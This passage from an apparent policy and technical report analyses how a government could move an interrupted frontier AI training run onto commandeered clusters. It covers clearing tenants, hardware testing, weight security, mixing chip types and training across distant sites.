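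Some of those customers are hospitals and public agencies. Losing the accelerators could stop the software a hospital uses to transcribe consultations or read scans, but its patient records would stay online because they normally run on ordinary servers. Cloud companies keep much US government and military work in separate regions, but defence contractors and local agencies also use the ordinary regions. The state therefore needs a list of what the accelerators are doing before it clears a cluster. A list of customers' names isn't enough, because one hospital may run both a vital service and a trivial one on the same site.

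Moving these users is difficult because the big developers have little spare computing capacity. Anthropic says in its filing that demand has consistently exceeded the computing it has available. Rules on where data can be kept may also prevent an operator from sending a hospital's work to a quiet data center abroad. Anthropic says that customers in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need capacity in their own region to meet these rules.

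The third candidate, the machines that serve the developer's own users, raises the fewest legal and technical problems. The developer already has access to these machines, its software runs on them and its staff know them. But taking them would reduce the income that pays for the training run, so it makes most sense to start with those that serve free users and use them for rollouts. For pre-training, a rival laboratory's research cluster is probably the least bad choice, even though taking it is most likely to provoke a fight between two powerful companies.

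The state would also have to decide who pays for the cluster under existing rental contracts. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion and Google at least $114.5 billion over several years, regardless of use. If a takeover order ignores such commitments, a displaced customer and its cloud provider could end up in a dispute over machines that neither controls.

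### Clearing out the old tenant

Stopping the jobs can be quick. Amazon sells spare capacity at a discount but can take it back with two minutes' warning, and Google gives as little as 30 seconds. Customers on these terms have to write software that saves its work often. A tenant with a guaranteed reservation may not have done so, and would lose all work since its last checkpoint if stopped abruptly. For inference, the operator stops sending new requests and lets the current ones finish, which takes minutes for a chatbot but may take hours for agents on long tasks. No operator has published how long it takes to clear the jobs from a site with 100,000 accelerators.

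Normal commercial notice is far too slow. Under the first SpaceX contract, either side could leave on 90 days' notice, which is most of the time needed for a 100-day run. Companies sometimes move faster. The night before the Colossus announcement, SpaceXAI told customers that it would retire eight models on 15 May, about ten days later. One customer complained of having just spent time and money moving to one of them. Willison asked whether those models had been running on Colossus 1, but there is no public answer.

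If a state gave a day's notice or none, the immediate danger would be a rush to other sites. Thousands of customers would try to rent the same remaining accelerators, and their software would automatically retry every failed request. The operator can limit the rush by cutting users off in groups and telling each group which other sites, if any, it can use.

The tenant's stored data is a bigger obstacle than its jobs. The SpaceX agreement includes "exabyte-scale storage", and copying a full exabyte (a million terabytes) over a link of one terabit per second would take 93 days, which is longer than the state can wait. The sensible course is to leave the data where it is, encrypt it with keys the old tenant holds, and give the training run separate storage. If there isn't enough free storage, new disks are much easier to find than new accelerators.

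The temporary drives inside each server need erasing, because they may hold customers' data or another laboratory's model. If a drive encrypts everything it stores, the operator can make the contents unreadable in seconds by destroying the key. Otherwise the operator has to overwrite the drive, which takes 50 minutes for a 15-terabyte drive that writes five gigabytes per second. Thousands of drives can be overwritten at the same time. The worst mistake would be to erase somebody's only copy of their data, which is easy to do when working late at night from an out-of-date inventory.

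### Transferring control and installing software

There are two ways to hand over control. In the simpler one, the developer becomes a tenant. The owner still runs the building, the network and low-level server management, and gives the developer's engineers accounts. Colossus 1 works roughly like this, with SpaceXAI as the owner and Anthropic as the user. The weakness is that the owner can still interfere. Musk said publicly that SpaceX reserved the right to reclaim the capacity if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity", but did not say who would judge that.

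In a full transfer, the new operator replaces every administrator account, password and security certificate on the servers, switches, storage, power equipment and cooling. This is necessary if the owner is hostile or the state doesn't trust the owner's staff. But the existing administrators know which pump sticks and which switch needs a restart after an update, and a government that locks them out will have to discover these faults during the training run. Tenancy is better wherever the owner cooperates. No public record shows how long either kind of transfer takes at this scale.

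The developer then installs its own software, including drivers for the accelerators, the library that moves data between them, the training program and tools to detect faults. If the new cluster uses the same chips as the old one, most of this should work with modest changes. But even one server with the wrong driver version may fail to join the run, or join it and stall thousands of others.

Even copying the software takes planning. Suppose the package is 30 gigabytes and the site has 25,000 servers, enough for 200,000 GPUs. Sending each server its own copy from one store with a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take about 17 hours. If servers pass copies on to one another, it should take well under an hour.

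### Testing the machines

Before a customer relies on a cluster, its engineers run acceptance tests to show that the machines meet the agreed standard. Billing can also depend on acceptance. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's contract with the cloud company Nscale provides for billing only once capacity is "delivered and accepted".

Testing goes from small to large:

1. Each accelerator does heavy arithmetic at full power, while software checks the answers, the memory and the temperature.
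2. The accelerators in a server or rack exchange data over the scale-up network.
3. Pairs of servers exchange data over the scale-out network, so that engineers can find a bad cable or port.
4. Larger and larger groups combine results as they would in training.
5. The whole cluster runs a short training job whose correct result is already known.

The order saves time because a fault is easy to find between two servers and very hard to find among 10,000.

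New clusters fail often at first. Imbue, an AI company that set up 4,092 H100s in 511 servers, wrote in 2024 that about a tenth of the servers did not start properly, and that an operator should then expect roughly 3% to break each week. A cluster that has run for months should initially be more reliable than a new one because its owner has already replaced the worst parts, which is one of the main technical advantages of taking over a cluster in place.

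But the old workload may have hidden some faults. An inference site can run for a year without anyone noticing a poor cable between two racks, but the first large training job will expose it. Engineers who are short of time should therefore check the links between servers first.

Faults continue throughout the run. The eight crashes a day mentioned earlier come from Meta's 2024 account of training Llama 3. Meta counted 419 unexpected stops in 54 days on 16,384 H100s and traced about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. That is roughly 54 stops a week on 2,048 servers, or about 2.6%, close to Imbue's 3%. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. ByteDance reported in 2025 that a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs was productive 97% of the time because its software quickly found and replaced faulty machines.

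If stops rise in proportion to the number of chips, then at Meta's rate a run would stop every 30 minutes on 100,000 H100s and every 14 minutes on 220,000. A 100,000-GPU run that needed 25 minutes to reload after every stop, like the 504-GPU run described earlier, would make almost no progress. The developer therefore has to bring tested recovery software, keep spare servers running, and replace a failed server without restarting the others.

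The owner's repair records would help a great deal. Meta researchers found in 2024 that a small number of servers caused a disproportionate share of failures on its research clusters. After they removed these "lemons", the failure rate of large jobs fell from 14% to 4%. The outgoing operator usually knows which machines keep breaking, so a takeover order should ask for the maintenance log along with the passwords. It should also keep the repair staff on site, because if 3% of servers need repair each week, a cluster of 12,500 needs more than 50 repairs a day.

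No source gives how long it takes to retest a large cluster after a change of tenant. A day or two of testing at full load seems a reasonable minimum, with repairs afterwards. A developer in a hurry could begin training on the parts that pass and add the rest later, though this would mean an extra restart or two.

### Loading the checkpoint and resuming

Based on the earlier figures, the checkpoint is quick to move. Over a 100-gigabit link, 80 terabytes of text would take less than two hours, and ten petabytes of images and video would take about nine days. Training can resume before all the data has arrived, provided the link delivers each part before the accelerators need it.

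Engineers should first repeat a few hundred steps that the old cluster had already completed. The model's error at each step should closely match the old record. If it doesn't, the cause might be a damaged file, a different software version or an accelerator that gives wrong answers without reporting a fault. Meta found several of these silent faults while training Llama 3. Explaining a mismatch could take an hour or a week, but resuming training without the comparison risks spending months on a damaged model.

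If the tenant cooperates, the chips match and the software has been prepared in advance, the steps whose duration can be estimated fit into about a week, though that is optimistic for a team that has not rehearsed. At Colossus 1, two willing companies seem to have needed four to eight weeks for an easier kind of work, although they did not face the urgency of a bombing. An unprepared takeover would more plausibly take three to eight weeks, and a cluster with unfamiliar chips could take longer.

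### Protecting the model

An enemy willing to bomb a model's training cluster would also like to steal the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the think tank RAND, Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal a model's parameters and judged that no developer could yet withstand the most capable states at their full effort. The original cluster may have had years of security work, but the replacement comes with people the developer does not know, equipment it did not choose and accounts that nobody has fully counted.

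Malicious firmware can remain on a server after its disks are erased. In 2019 the security company Eclypsium rented a server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the firmware of its management chip and returned it. When the researchers rented the same machine again, the change was still there. The developer should therefore reinstall the firmware on every server and network switch from a trusted copy. Some machines will fail during the update, so it should be done before the acceptance tests.

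Outside connections need the same attention, because an inference site sends answers to millions of users and so gives a thief many routes out. Engineers should close these routes before the checkpoint arrives. Copying out a 7.7-terabyte checkpoint takes about 17 hours over a one-gigabit link but 71 days over a ten-megabit one, so a strict bandwidth limit makes theft slow enough to notice. The run still needs one fast link to send copies off-site. That link should carry only encrypted data, to a single destination that the developer controls.

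Recent accelerators offer some protection against the owner's staff. Nvidia's H100 and later chips have a confidential mode that prevents the host's software from reading what is on the chip. This mode needs careful setup, can slow some work and is weaker against a person who can open the server. Background checks on technicians normally take weeks or months, so in the first days the developer would have to rely on escorts, cameras and a rule that nobody works on the machines alone.

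Sabotage might be a greater danger than theft, because the attacker has already shown that it wants to stop the run. The attacker could slightly alter training data or a checkpoint, and the engineers might not notice for weeks. Comparing each file's digital fingerprint with a record kept elsewhere takes little work and detects changes made after the record was created.

Security can delay training even without an attack. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Securing firmware, accounts and outside links might take several extra days, a small part of a 100-day run. A government at war would be tempted to accept more risk, but skipping that work could let the state that bombed the first cluster steal the finished model.

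## Making different chips and networks train one model within a site

A developer can resume training quickly only if the source cluster runs the model at a useful speed. That speed depends on the links between the chips as much as on the chips themselves. The easiest replacement has the same chips and the same kind of network as the destroyed cluster. Switching to another maker's chips may take months of software work. Mixing faster and slower chips from one maker is a smaller problem than press reports about Colossus 1 suggest.

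### How engineers split a model

Engineers commonly split a training run in four ways, and each puts a different load on the network. *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model with 100 billion parameters and 96 layers, which pass 8,192 numbers per token from one to the next. Those dimensions are enough to estimate how much data each split sends. The estimates assume H100s at 40% utilisation and a scale-out network of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second per chip.

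In tensor parallelism, several chips share each calculation inside a layer. They combine their partial results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, and must wait for each exchange to finish before continuing. With eight chips, one sequence of 4,096 tokens takes about 0.8 seconds of arithmetic and requires each chip to send about 45 gigabytes. Sending the results takes 0.1 seconds over NVLink but 0.9 seconds over the scale-out network, which would bring the total to more than twice the arithmetic time. Engineers therefore keep tensor parallelism inside the scale-up network.

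In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds some of the layers and passes its output to the next group. That output is only 67 megabytes per sequence, which takes just over a millisecond to send over the scale-out network, and the chips can keep calculating while they send it. The drawback is that the last group must wait for the first results to reach it, and faster groups must wait for the slowest one.

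In data parallelism, several copies of the model process different data and combine their proposed changes once per step. If each copy is split across 64 chips, each chip handles about 3 gigabytes of changes and sends roughly twice that. The sending takes about 0.13 seconds of a step that may last several seconds.

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks called experts. The experts are on different chips, so the tokens have to travel to them and back. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *HAPMoE*, estimate the data sent as

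*S* × *H* × *b* × *k* × (1 − 1/*E*)

where *S* is the number of tokens, *H* the numbers per token, *b* the bytes per number, *k* the experts that each token uses and *E* the number of chip groups that share the experts. For their 122-billion-parameter test model, with eight groups and two experts per token, this comes to 88 megabytes for each trip. Counting trips in both directions, forward and back through all 48 layers, the total is about 17 gigabytes per sequence. That takes about a third of a second on the scale-out network, against roughly two seconds of arithmetic on one H100. Models that send each token to more experts need more bandwidth.

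### The links a source cluster needs

The table gives the peak speed per chip in each direction, in gigabytes per second, from the makers' specifications. Makers often advertise the sum of both directions, which is twice as high.

| Accelerator | Scale-up speed | Chips in one scale-up network | Scale-out speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 450 | 8 | 50 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 900 | 72 | 50 |
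| Nvidia GB300 | 900 | 72 | 100 |
| AMD MI325X | 448 | 8 | 50 |
| Google Ironwood TPU | 600 | 9,216 | about 12.5 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 640 | 64 | 25 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 392 | 384 | 50 |

InfiniBand and Ethernet cards come in the same speeds, so the choice between them affects software and tuning more than bandwidth. An H100 and an MI325X have nearly the same total bandwidth to neighbouring chips, but a transfer between two chips is much slower on the MI325X. The H100's NVLink runs through a switch, so the chip can send to any one neighbour at its full 450 gigabytes per second, while the MI325X divides its total among seven separate links of 64 each. Google's scale-out network looks slow, but a training run needs it only when it outgrows a pod of 9,216 chips.

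For pre-training, a source cluster therefore needs a scale-up network of at least eight chips, a fast network card for every chip or almost every chip, and enough switches for all the chips to send at once. It also needs remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card read and write an accelerator's memory without going through the server's main processor.

Training speed also depends on a chip's memory, so a planner who chooses clusters by H100e alone may pick the slower one. One of the four chip types that Tang and colleagues tested was rated at least one and a half times as fast as an Nvidia A100 but had only 32 gigabytes of memory. It trained the 100-billion-parameter model at 99.5 tokens per second. A chip with less arithmetic speed than an A100 but 96 gigabytes of memory reached 136.9 tokens per second.

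Servers bought for inference often lack the network cards that training needs. If eight accelerators share one 200-gigabit card, each gets about 3 gigabytes per second, a sixteenth of the speed in the examples above. Data parallelism then takes 2 seconds per step instead of 0.13. The expert traffic takes over 5 seconds per sequence, more than twice as long as the arithmetic. There may also be too few switches for all the servers to send at full speed at once.

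But a site that does inference today may have a fast network, because its owner may have built it for training. Colossus 1 has a 400-gigabit Ethernet link for each of its original H100s, although Anthropic rented the site for inference. Some operators also give inference sites fast networks to spread a mixture-of-experts model over several servers. The state therefore has to inspect each site's network, or at least the purchase records.

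Even a cluster with the right hardware may perform poorly. For *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) tested GPU clouds for the research firm SemiAnalysis, using network and training checks similar to the acceptance tests described earlier. Some cloud companies first tried to turn on RDMA under Kubernetes, a common system for managing clusters, while preparing for the test. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* also lists operators' mistakes that slow a cluster down, such as leaving direct transfers between network cards and GPUs switched off. Engineers can fix a wrong setting within hours of finding it.

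### Adding a missing network

If the cards and switches aren't there, the state has to buy and install them, but some servers have no free slot for another card and can't be used. Giving 100,000 accelerators a 400-gigabit link each, using switches with 128 ports at that speed, takes about 3,900 switches and 300,000 links in a full three-layer network. Most links need an optical module at each end to turn electrical signals into light.

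Installation alone could take weeks. As an illustration, 200 technicians who each laid, cleaned and tested 30 links a day would need 50 days. Labour could therefore delay the project even if every part were already in stock.

Getting the switches and optical modules could take much longer. In December 2025 TrendForce, a market research firm, reported that Nvidia had reserved so much production of one type of laser used in optical modules that waiting times stretched beyond 2027. A buyer with no claim on existing stock could therefore wait longer than the interrupted training run would take. A priority order would help, because suppliers already sell switches and modules as standard products. The state could also take modules from unfinished data centers, or any that survived at the destroyed site.

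A smaller network is far easier to build. Two layers of the same switches can connect 8,192 accelerators with 192 switches and about 16,400 links. This network is too small for a frontier pre-training run but large enough for a useful part of reinforcement learning, such as updating a model while other sites generate rollouts. Wiring a whole inference site for pre-training makes sense only if no existing training cluster is available.

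### The same chips, or another generation from the same maker

Moving from one H100 cluster to another with a different network mostly requires configuration changes. Nvidia's communication library works over InfiniBand, Ethernet and Amazon's own network, although Amazon's needs an extra plug-in. Engineers have to tell the software which servers share a switch, then measure and tune the speed. This would probably take a team that knows its software a few days to two weeks.

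Moving between chip generations takes more work because the best way to split the model changes. A developer whose cluster had 72 chips in each scale-up network may have spread tensor or expert parallelism over all 72. On H100 servers, that group has to shrink to eight chips, and the developer has to redistribute the layers and experts. Software must also rearrange the checkpoint, which is stored in pieces that match the old split. Modern training libraries can do this, but the developer should test the process before needing it.

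Some of the fastest kernels, small programs that each perform one calculation on an accelerator, also depend on the chip. FlashAttention-3, a popular kernel for the attention calculation in language models, uses instructions specific to the H100 generation, so Nvidia's newer Blackwell data center chips need another version. A developer that has already trained on both generations will have both versions ready.

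Number formats can slow the run down further. A run that used Blackwell chips' fast 4-bit arithmetic would have to switch to 8 bits on H100s, which lack it. The run would lose more speed than the H100e figures indicate, because those compare chips at 8 bits. The team would also have to check that the model still learns in the same way. Altogether, a prepared team might move the run to a different chip generation within one to three weeks.

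### Another maker's chips

Moving to chips from a different company can require changes at almost every layer of software. *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU* (2026) describes switching from the PyTorch programming framework to JAX, changing the arrangement of the chips, correcting how the software divides the model, adjusting compiler settings, replacing the optimiser library and data loader, and converting the finished checkpoint. These changes were for fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model and is much smaller than a frontier run.

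The compiler translates the developer's program into instructions for the chip. It handles ordinary operations well but may handle unusual ones badly, so engineers write their own kernels for those. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) describes how engineers moved 16 kernels from GPUs to MTIA, Meta's own accelerator. Eleven worked without rewriting and were fast enough to use. The other five needed rewriting, in some cases because the two chips need different strategies. Some kernels had relied on GPUs filling unspecified values with zeros, which the Triton language does not guarantee.

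Coding agents can now do some of this work. *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (2026) reports one small job in which moving the code to a TPU with an established software library changed five files and added 135 lines. Training took 2.44 hours on the TPU, compared with 3.68 on the original GPU, an Nvidia L4. A newer library cut this to 1.98 hours with fewer code changes, though the accuracy narrowly missed the study's target. In one failure, older library versions did not recognise the TPU and ran the model on the server's main processor without warning, which an engineer in a hurry could mistake for a slow accelerator.

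The model must also keep learning as it did before. Chips from different makers add numbers in different orders and round them differently, and the small differences can build up over thousands of steps. *TrainBridge* (2026) sets a useful standard for moving a small language model from Nvidia GPUs to Huawei's Ascend 910C by requiring the new program to reach the target error at the same training step as the old one. Tang and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each of their four chip types and compared its error with a run on A100s. The average difference was between 0.4% and 1.2%, within their limit of 1.5%. That makes serious faults less likely, but 300 steps is a short test for a run that lasts months.

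Such faults can affect experienced teams too. Anthropic disclosed in September 2025 that a compiler bug on TPUs had sometimes made Claude choose the wrong next word for more than a week. That bug affected inference, where users can see bad answers. A similar error in a training run might be harder to notice because it might only make the model learn slightly worse.

The experience of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, suggests that moving training to different chips can take a long time. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a successful training run for a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers at its offices. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend for inference. Ascend chips can train a large model, as Huawei had shown by training its 135-billion-parameter Pangu Ultra on 8,192 of them. But Huawei had built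 its software for Ascend from the start, while DeepSeek had years of code written for Nvidia chips.

It is therefore safer to assume that an unprepared developer would need several months rather than several weeks. Anthropic is better placed than most, because it already trains on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium. If an enemy destroyed the Trainium site at New Carlisle, Anthropic could look for replacements among all three. A state that wants this flexibility should pay the developer to keep a second version of the training software working and to train a small model with it after every major change.

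Poorly run clouds can add to the trouble. Nanos and colleagues found that companies offering both Nvidia and AMD chips ran their AMD clusters much less well than their Nvidia ones, often without detailed monitoring or a properly working job scheduler. A developer might port its code successfully and then lose days to misconfigured servers.

### Colossus 1 and the cost of waiting

If one run uses chips of different speeds, the fast ones may have to wait for the slow ones, which is called the straggler effect. Tom's Hardware blames it for poor utilisation at Colossus 1, which it says has about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak arithmetic speed, so the site has roughly 200,000 chips at the H100's speed and 20,000 at 2.5 times that speed.

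Together those chips could do 200,000 + 20,000 × 2.5 = 250,000 units of work in the time an H100 takes to do one. If every chip gets an equal share, each GB200 also completes only one unit and then waits. The cluster does 220,000 units, or 88% of what it could. More generally, *n* slow chips at speed 1 and *m* fast chips at speed *v* achieve

(*n* + *m*) / (*n* + *vm*)

of their combined speed.

The mix therefore reduces the cluster's throughput by 12%. Meta and Google typically reach 40% utilisation or more, according to Tom's Hardware. A cluster that would reach 40% with identical chips should still reach about 35% with this mix, well above the reported 11% that the article connects with it. A fixed difference in speed causes the same 12% loss whether the cluster has 220 chips or 220,000, although the article calls the effect "exponential" at the larger size. Random slowdowns do get worse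 with size, because a larger cluster is more likely to contain a chip that is temporarily slow.

The 11% figure covered xAI's whole fleet of around 500,000 GPUs over a few recent weeks, not Colossus 1 specifically. It came from an internal xAI memo, and The Information reported it from a person who had seen the data. Tom's Hardware took the explanation about mixed chips from Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment firm. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* quotes the memo's description of the company's training performance as "embarrassingly low", but doesn't mention the chip mix.

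Other explanations are more plausible. The Information points out that training demand comes in bursts, because researchers run an experiment and then stop to study the results. If the fleet's average included idle chips, jobs running at 33% utilisation on a third of the GPUs would produce the 11% figure. Mujtaba, in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, blames poorly optimised software. A 16-bit run would also look half as efficient if xAI measured it against the chips' 8-bit peak speed. Nobody outside xAI has published enough data to choose between these explanations.

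The Tom's Hardware headline that the mixed design could not be used to train Grok is also overstated. xAI said in July 2025 that it had used Colossus, then a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, for the reinforcement learning of Grok 4. A state should not reject a cluster just because it contains two or three generations of chip.

The opposite mix would be far worse. With 200,000 GB200s and 20,000 H100s, equal shares would give 220,000 of 520,000 units, or 42%. Leaving out the H100s would give 500,000, or 96%. When only a few chips in a cluster are slow, the easiest solution is often to switch them off or give them other work.

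### Giving faster chips more work

Engineers can recover most of the loss by giving each chip a share of the work that matches its speed. In data parallelism, a group of GB200s could process five sequences in the time a group of H100s of the same size processes two. The software then weights their results by the number of sequences. At Colossus 1, this would in principle recover the full 250,000 units. In pipeline parallelism, the faster group takes more layers, but the match is rarely perfect because a group can't easily take half a layer.

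Memory has to be balanced as well as speed. The first groups in a pipeline must store more unfinished work than the later ones, so Tang and colleagues put the chips with the most memory at the front. *Poseidon* (2026) shows that equalising the calculation time of every group can make training slower. Among chips of one type, its best plans give few layers to the first groups, more to the middle ones and fewer again to the last.

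The largest of these experiments is by Tang and colleagues. They connected four types of chip, 256 of each, and put each type in its own part of the pipeline so that different types exchanged data only between groups of layers. They compared the mixed cluster's speed with the combined speed of four separate clusters, each training the same model on one type of chip. The mixed cluster reached 104% of that combined speed with a batch (the amount of data processed per step) of 8 million tokens, but only 77% with a batch of 2 million, the size each separate cluster had used.

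The 104% figure can exceed 100% because some chips lacked memory when they trained alone and had to repeat calculations to save space. In the mixed cluster, chips with more memory did the work that needed it. The larger batch also gave the pipeline more to do between pauses. For an interrupted run, the 77% is probably the better guide, because the batch size is part of the training recipe and the developer may not want to quadruple it halfway through.

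Tang and colleagues also found that splitting the layers evenly made each step take 26% longer on a cluster with 384 chips of one type and 1,024 of another. Fan and colleagues tested smaller clusters of Nvidia H800s, AMD MI300Xs and Huawei Ascend 910Bs. On mixed clusters of 32 chips, an even split cut the speed to between 56% and 85% of what their planning software achieved, according to their table. The text of the paper gives a lower range, so the exact loss is uncertain. The AMD and Nvidia mix lost less speed than either of the mixes with Ascend chips.

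In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) connected a server of eight Nvidia H200s to a server of eight AMD MI325Xs. They gave 17 layers of an eight-billion-parameter model to the Nvidia chips and 15 to the AMD chips. Together, the servers trained this model at 98% of the speed of the Nvidia server alone, and a seven-billion-parameter model at 94%. These speeds appear to be per GPU. This was an easy test, because the AMD server alone was already within 8% of the Nvidia server's speed. Training still froze often during development and took extensive debugging to stabilize.

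These experiments were all far below frontier scale. The biggest cluster Tang and colleagues tested had 2,432 chips, each slower than an A100. Together they would equal fewer than 800 H100e, less than a thousandth of the 1.1 million that a state might need to replace. Fan and colleagues warn that larger clusters may have more network congestion and failures than their experiments did. The results show that the method works, but not how reliably it would run on 100,000 chips from two makers.

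Extra chips also don't always help. In *Tangram* (2026), a model took 32 seconds per training step on four A100s. Adding eight older V100s cut this to 20 seconds, but adding four more V100s with half as much memory brought no further gain. *Sailor* (2025) describes software that chooses which chips to use. Given 128 A100s and 128 V100s for a small model, it used none of the V100s.

A state would do best to train on one type of chip and use the others for rollouts. Even then, two types of chip may calculate slightly different probabilities from the same model, which can destabilize reinforcement learning unless the developer corrects for it. China may find it harder to avoid mixing chips in training because its chips are so varied. The Poseidon experiments are the most relevant to that case because they trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 288 Huawei chips of three types. However, they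 compared different planning programs and did not compare the mixed cluster with a uniform one.

A country with enough identical chips in several places could train across those sites instead of mixing chip types within one. In Sailor's simulations of a model with 350 million parameters, A100s spread over two cloud regions trained up to twice as fast as a mixture of A100s and V100s in one zone. The model was tiny by frontier standards, so it put little load on the links between regions.

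## Dividing the work among sites that stay apart

If no single source cluster is large enough, the developer must train the model on several at once. Two clusters in different cities can do this if a very fast fibre link joins them, or if the developer changes the training method so that the clusters rarely need to exchange data. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because most of its computing can run on scattered chips with ordinary network connections.

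### How much data the sites must exchange

The simplest arrangement is data parallelism between sites, in which each site sends the others its gradients, or proposed changes to the model, at every step. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, the gradients take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each. Two sites need 40 seconds to exchange them at 400 gigabits per second, and 1.6 seconds at 10 terabits per second. Traffic increases with more sites, and eight sites in a ring would each send 3.5 terabytes.

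Whether that is slow depends on the length of a training step. DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, took about 235,000 steps to train, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Over 100 days, that would be one step every 37 seconds. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a much larger hypothetical 100-day run with a step every 4.8 seconds. If the chips waited for each exchange, a 400-gigabit link would roughly double the training time with 37-second steps and multiply it by nine with 4.8-second steps. At 10 terabits, training would take about 4% longer with 37-second steps and 33% longer with 4.8-second steps.

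The chips can send the gradients for some layers while still calculating others, so they don't have to wait for the whole exchange. In simulations of a model with 5 billion parameters, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) found that two sites taking five seconds per training step needed 23 gigabits per second to keep their chips busy 95% of the time. If that requirement grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with 1 trillion would need about 4.6 terabits per second.

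### The links that exist today

The owners of the largest US sites don't publish the speed of the links between them. The most promising known pair of sites belongs to Microsoft, which announced in November 2025 that it had connected its Fairwater site in Atlanta to another in Wisconsin so that they could work on the same training job. Epoch AI put the Wisconsin site at about 450,000 H100e in spring 2026 and the Atlanta site at about 740,000 in mid-June. Together they would slightly exceed the 1.1 million H100e that the state might need to replace.

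Google has groups of sites that are much closer together. In mid-June 2026, four sites around Omaha, Council Bluffs, Papillion and Lincoln had about 510,000 H100 equivalents, and three around Columbus, Ohio, had about 520,000. Epoch AI notes that Google has already trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings.

Abilene and Prometheus, the two mainly Nvidia sites that could together replace Colossus 2, belong to Oracle and Meta respectively. There is no public sign of a dedicated link between them. A state choosing clusters should therefore consider a slightly smaller pair with a working link before a larger pair without one.

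### Synchronous training over dedicated fibre

In 2025 Nvidia synchronously trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers about 1,000 kilometres apart and reported more than 96% of the speed of a single site. The run used about 3,000 GPUs, so it is good evidence that the method works but weaker evidence that it would work on clusters a hundred times larger.

Epoch AI calculated that 23 hypothetical sites on a 4,800-kilometre network would need 6,000 terabits per second between neighbours to train a 72-trillion-parameter model. That bandwidth would keep the added training time to at most 5%. A 1-trillion-parameter model needs far less bandwidth. One pair of fibres can carry 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second each, so 10 terabits per second takes 13 channels.

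The government could afford to lay new fibre. Epoch AI puts underground installation at about $53,000 per kilometre, or $53 million for a 1,000-kilometre route. But digging and getting permits across several states would take far too long in an emergency, so the government has to use fibre already in the ground. If a cable is in service and has spare channels, engineers mainly need to add equipment at each end. An unused cable also needs working amplifiers along the route. The government could use its emergency communications powers to free channels by displacing other traffic.

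Distance adds a delay that extra bandwidth cannot remove. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre. Epoch AI considers this negligible, but *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) finds that even tens to hundreds of kilometres can significantly reduce GPU utilisation. The disagreement may come from how the software divides the data it sends between sites. One large transfer incurs the delay once or twice, while 500 small transfers made one after another over 1,000 kilometres would add at least 2.5 seconds. Software tuned for a single building may therefore need changes.

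The sites can also divide the model itself, with some layers in one city and the rest in another. *PowerScale* (2026) says that Microsoft's joined sites work this way. The traffic between sites then grows with the amount of data processed, whereas gradients take up 2 terabytes however small the batch is. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) summarises earlier work in which training across cloud regions stayed fast when the layers were split but slowed sharply when the data was split. Splitting the layers cost more in data-transfer fees, but those should matter little to a state at war. A more serious concern is that neither site can continue when the other fails.

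Two clusters need more than fast fibre to work as one. *ScaleAcross* (2026) lists other requirements, including software that can find and manage machines at every site and keep different tenants' traffic apart. Two companies that have never connected their clusters would have to agree on addresses, access rules and monitoring before the first joint training step. Unless the sites are already linked and have rehearsed, synchronous training between cities is a poor choice for the first weeks after an attack.

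### Exchanging updates rarely

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described a method that needs much less communication. Each site trains alone for many steps before it shares its progress:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, *θ*.
2. Site *m* trains for *H* steps on its own data, usually with a standard optimiser called AdamW, and reaches its own parameters, *θₘ*.
3. It calculates the difference, *Δₘ* = *θ* − *θₘ*.
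4. The *M* sites average their differences: *Δ* = (*Δ₁* + … + *Δ*<sub>*M*</sub>) / *M*.
5. An outer optimiser treats *Δ* as a gradient and updates *θ*. It uses momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into the new one. Every site then starts the next round from the new *θ*.

If the sites exchange updates every 100 steps, the 40-second transfer at 400 gigabits per second averages 0.4 seconds per step. With 37-second steps, the sites pause for 40 seconds about once an hour and lose 1% of their time. With 4.8-second steps, they pause every eight minutes and lose about 8%.

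Later versions reduce the pauses further. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into pieces and sends them at different times while training continues. Engineers can also round each number to 4 bits, which shrinks the 2-terabyte update to half a terabyte. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports a test on a 2-billion-parameter model in which rounding to 4 bits raised the model's error by 0.09%, but rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

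Ordinary DiLoCo still has to wait for slow or failed sites. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* and Decoupled DiLoCo both try to fix this. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a central program combines updates from whichever sites are ready, and the others catch up later, so the run could continue after an enemy bombed one of its sites. The central program and its saved state would need a backup elsewhere.

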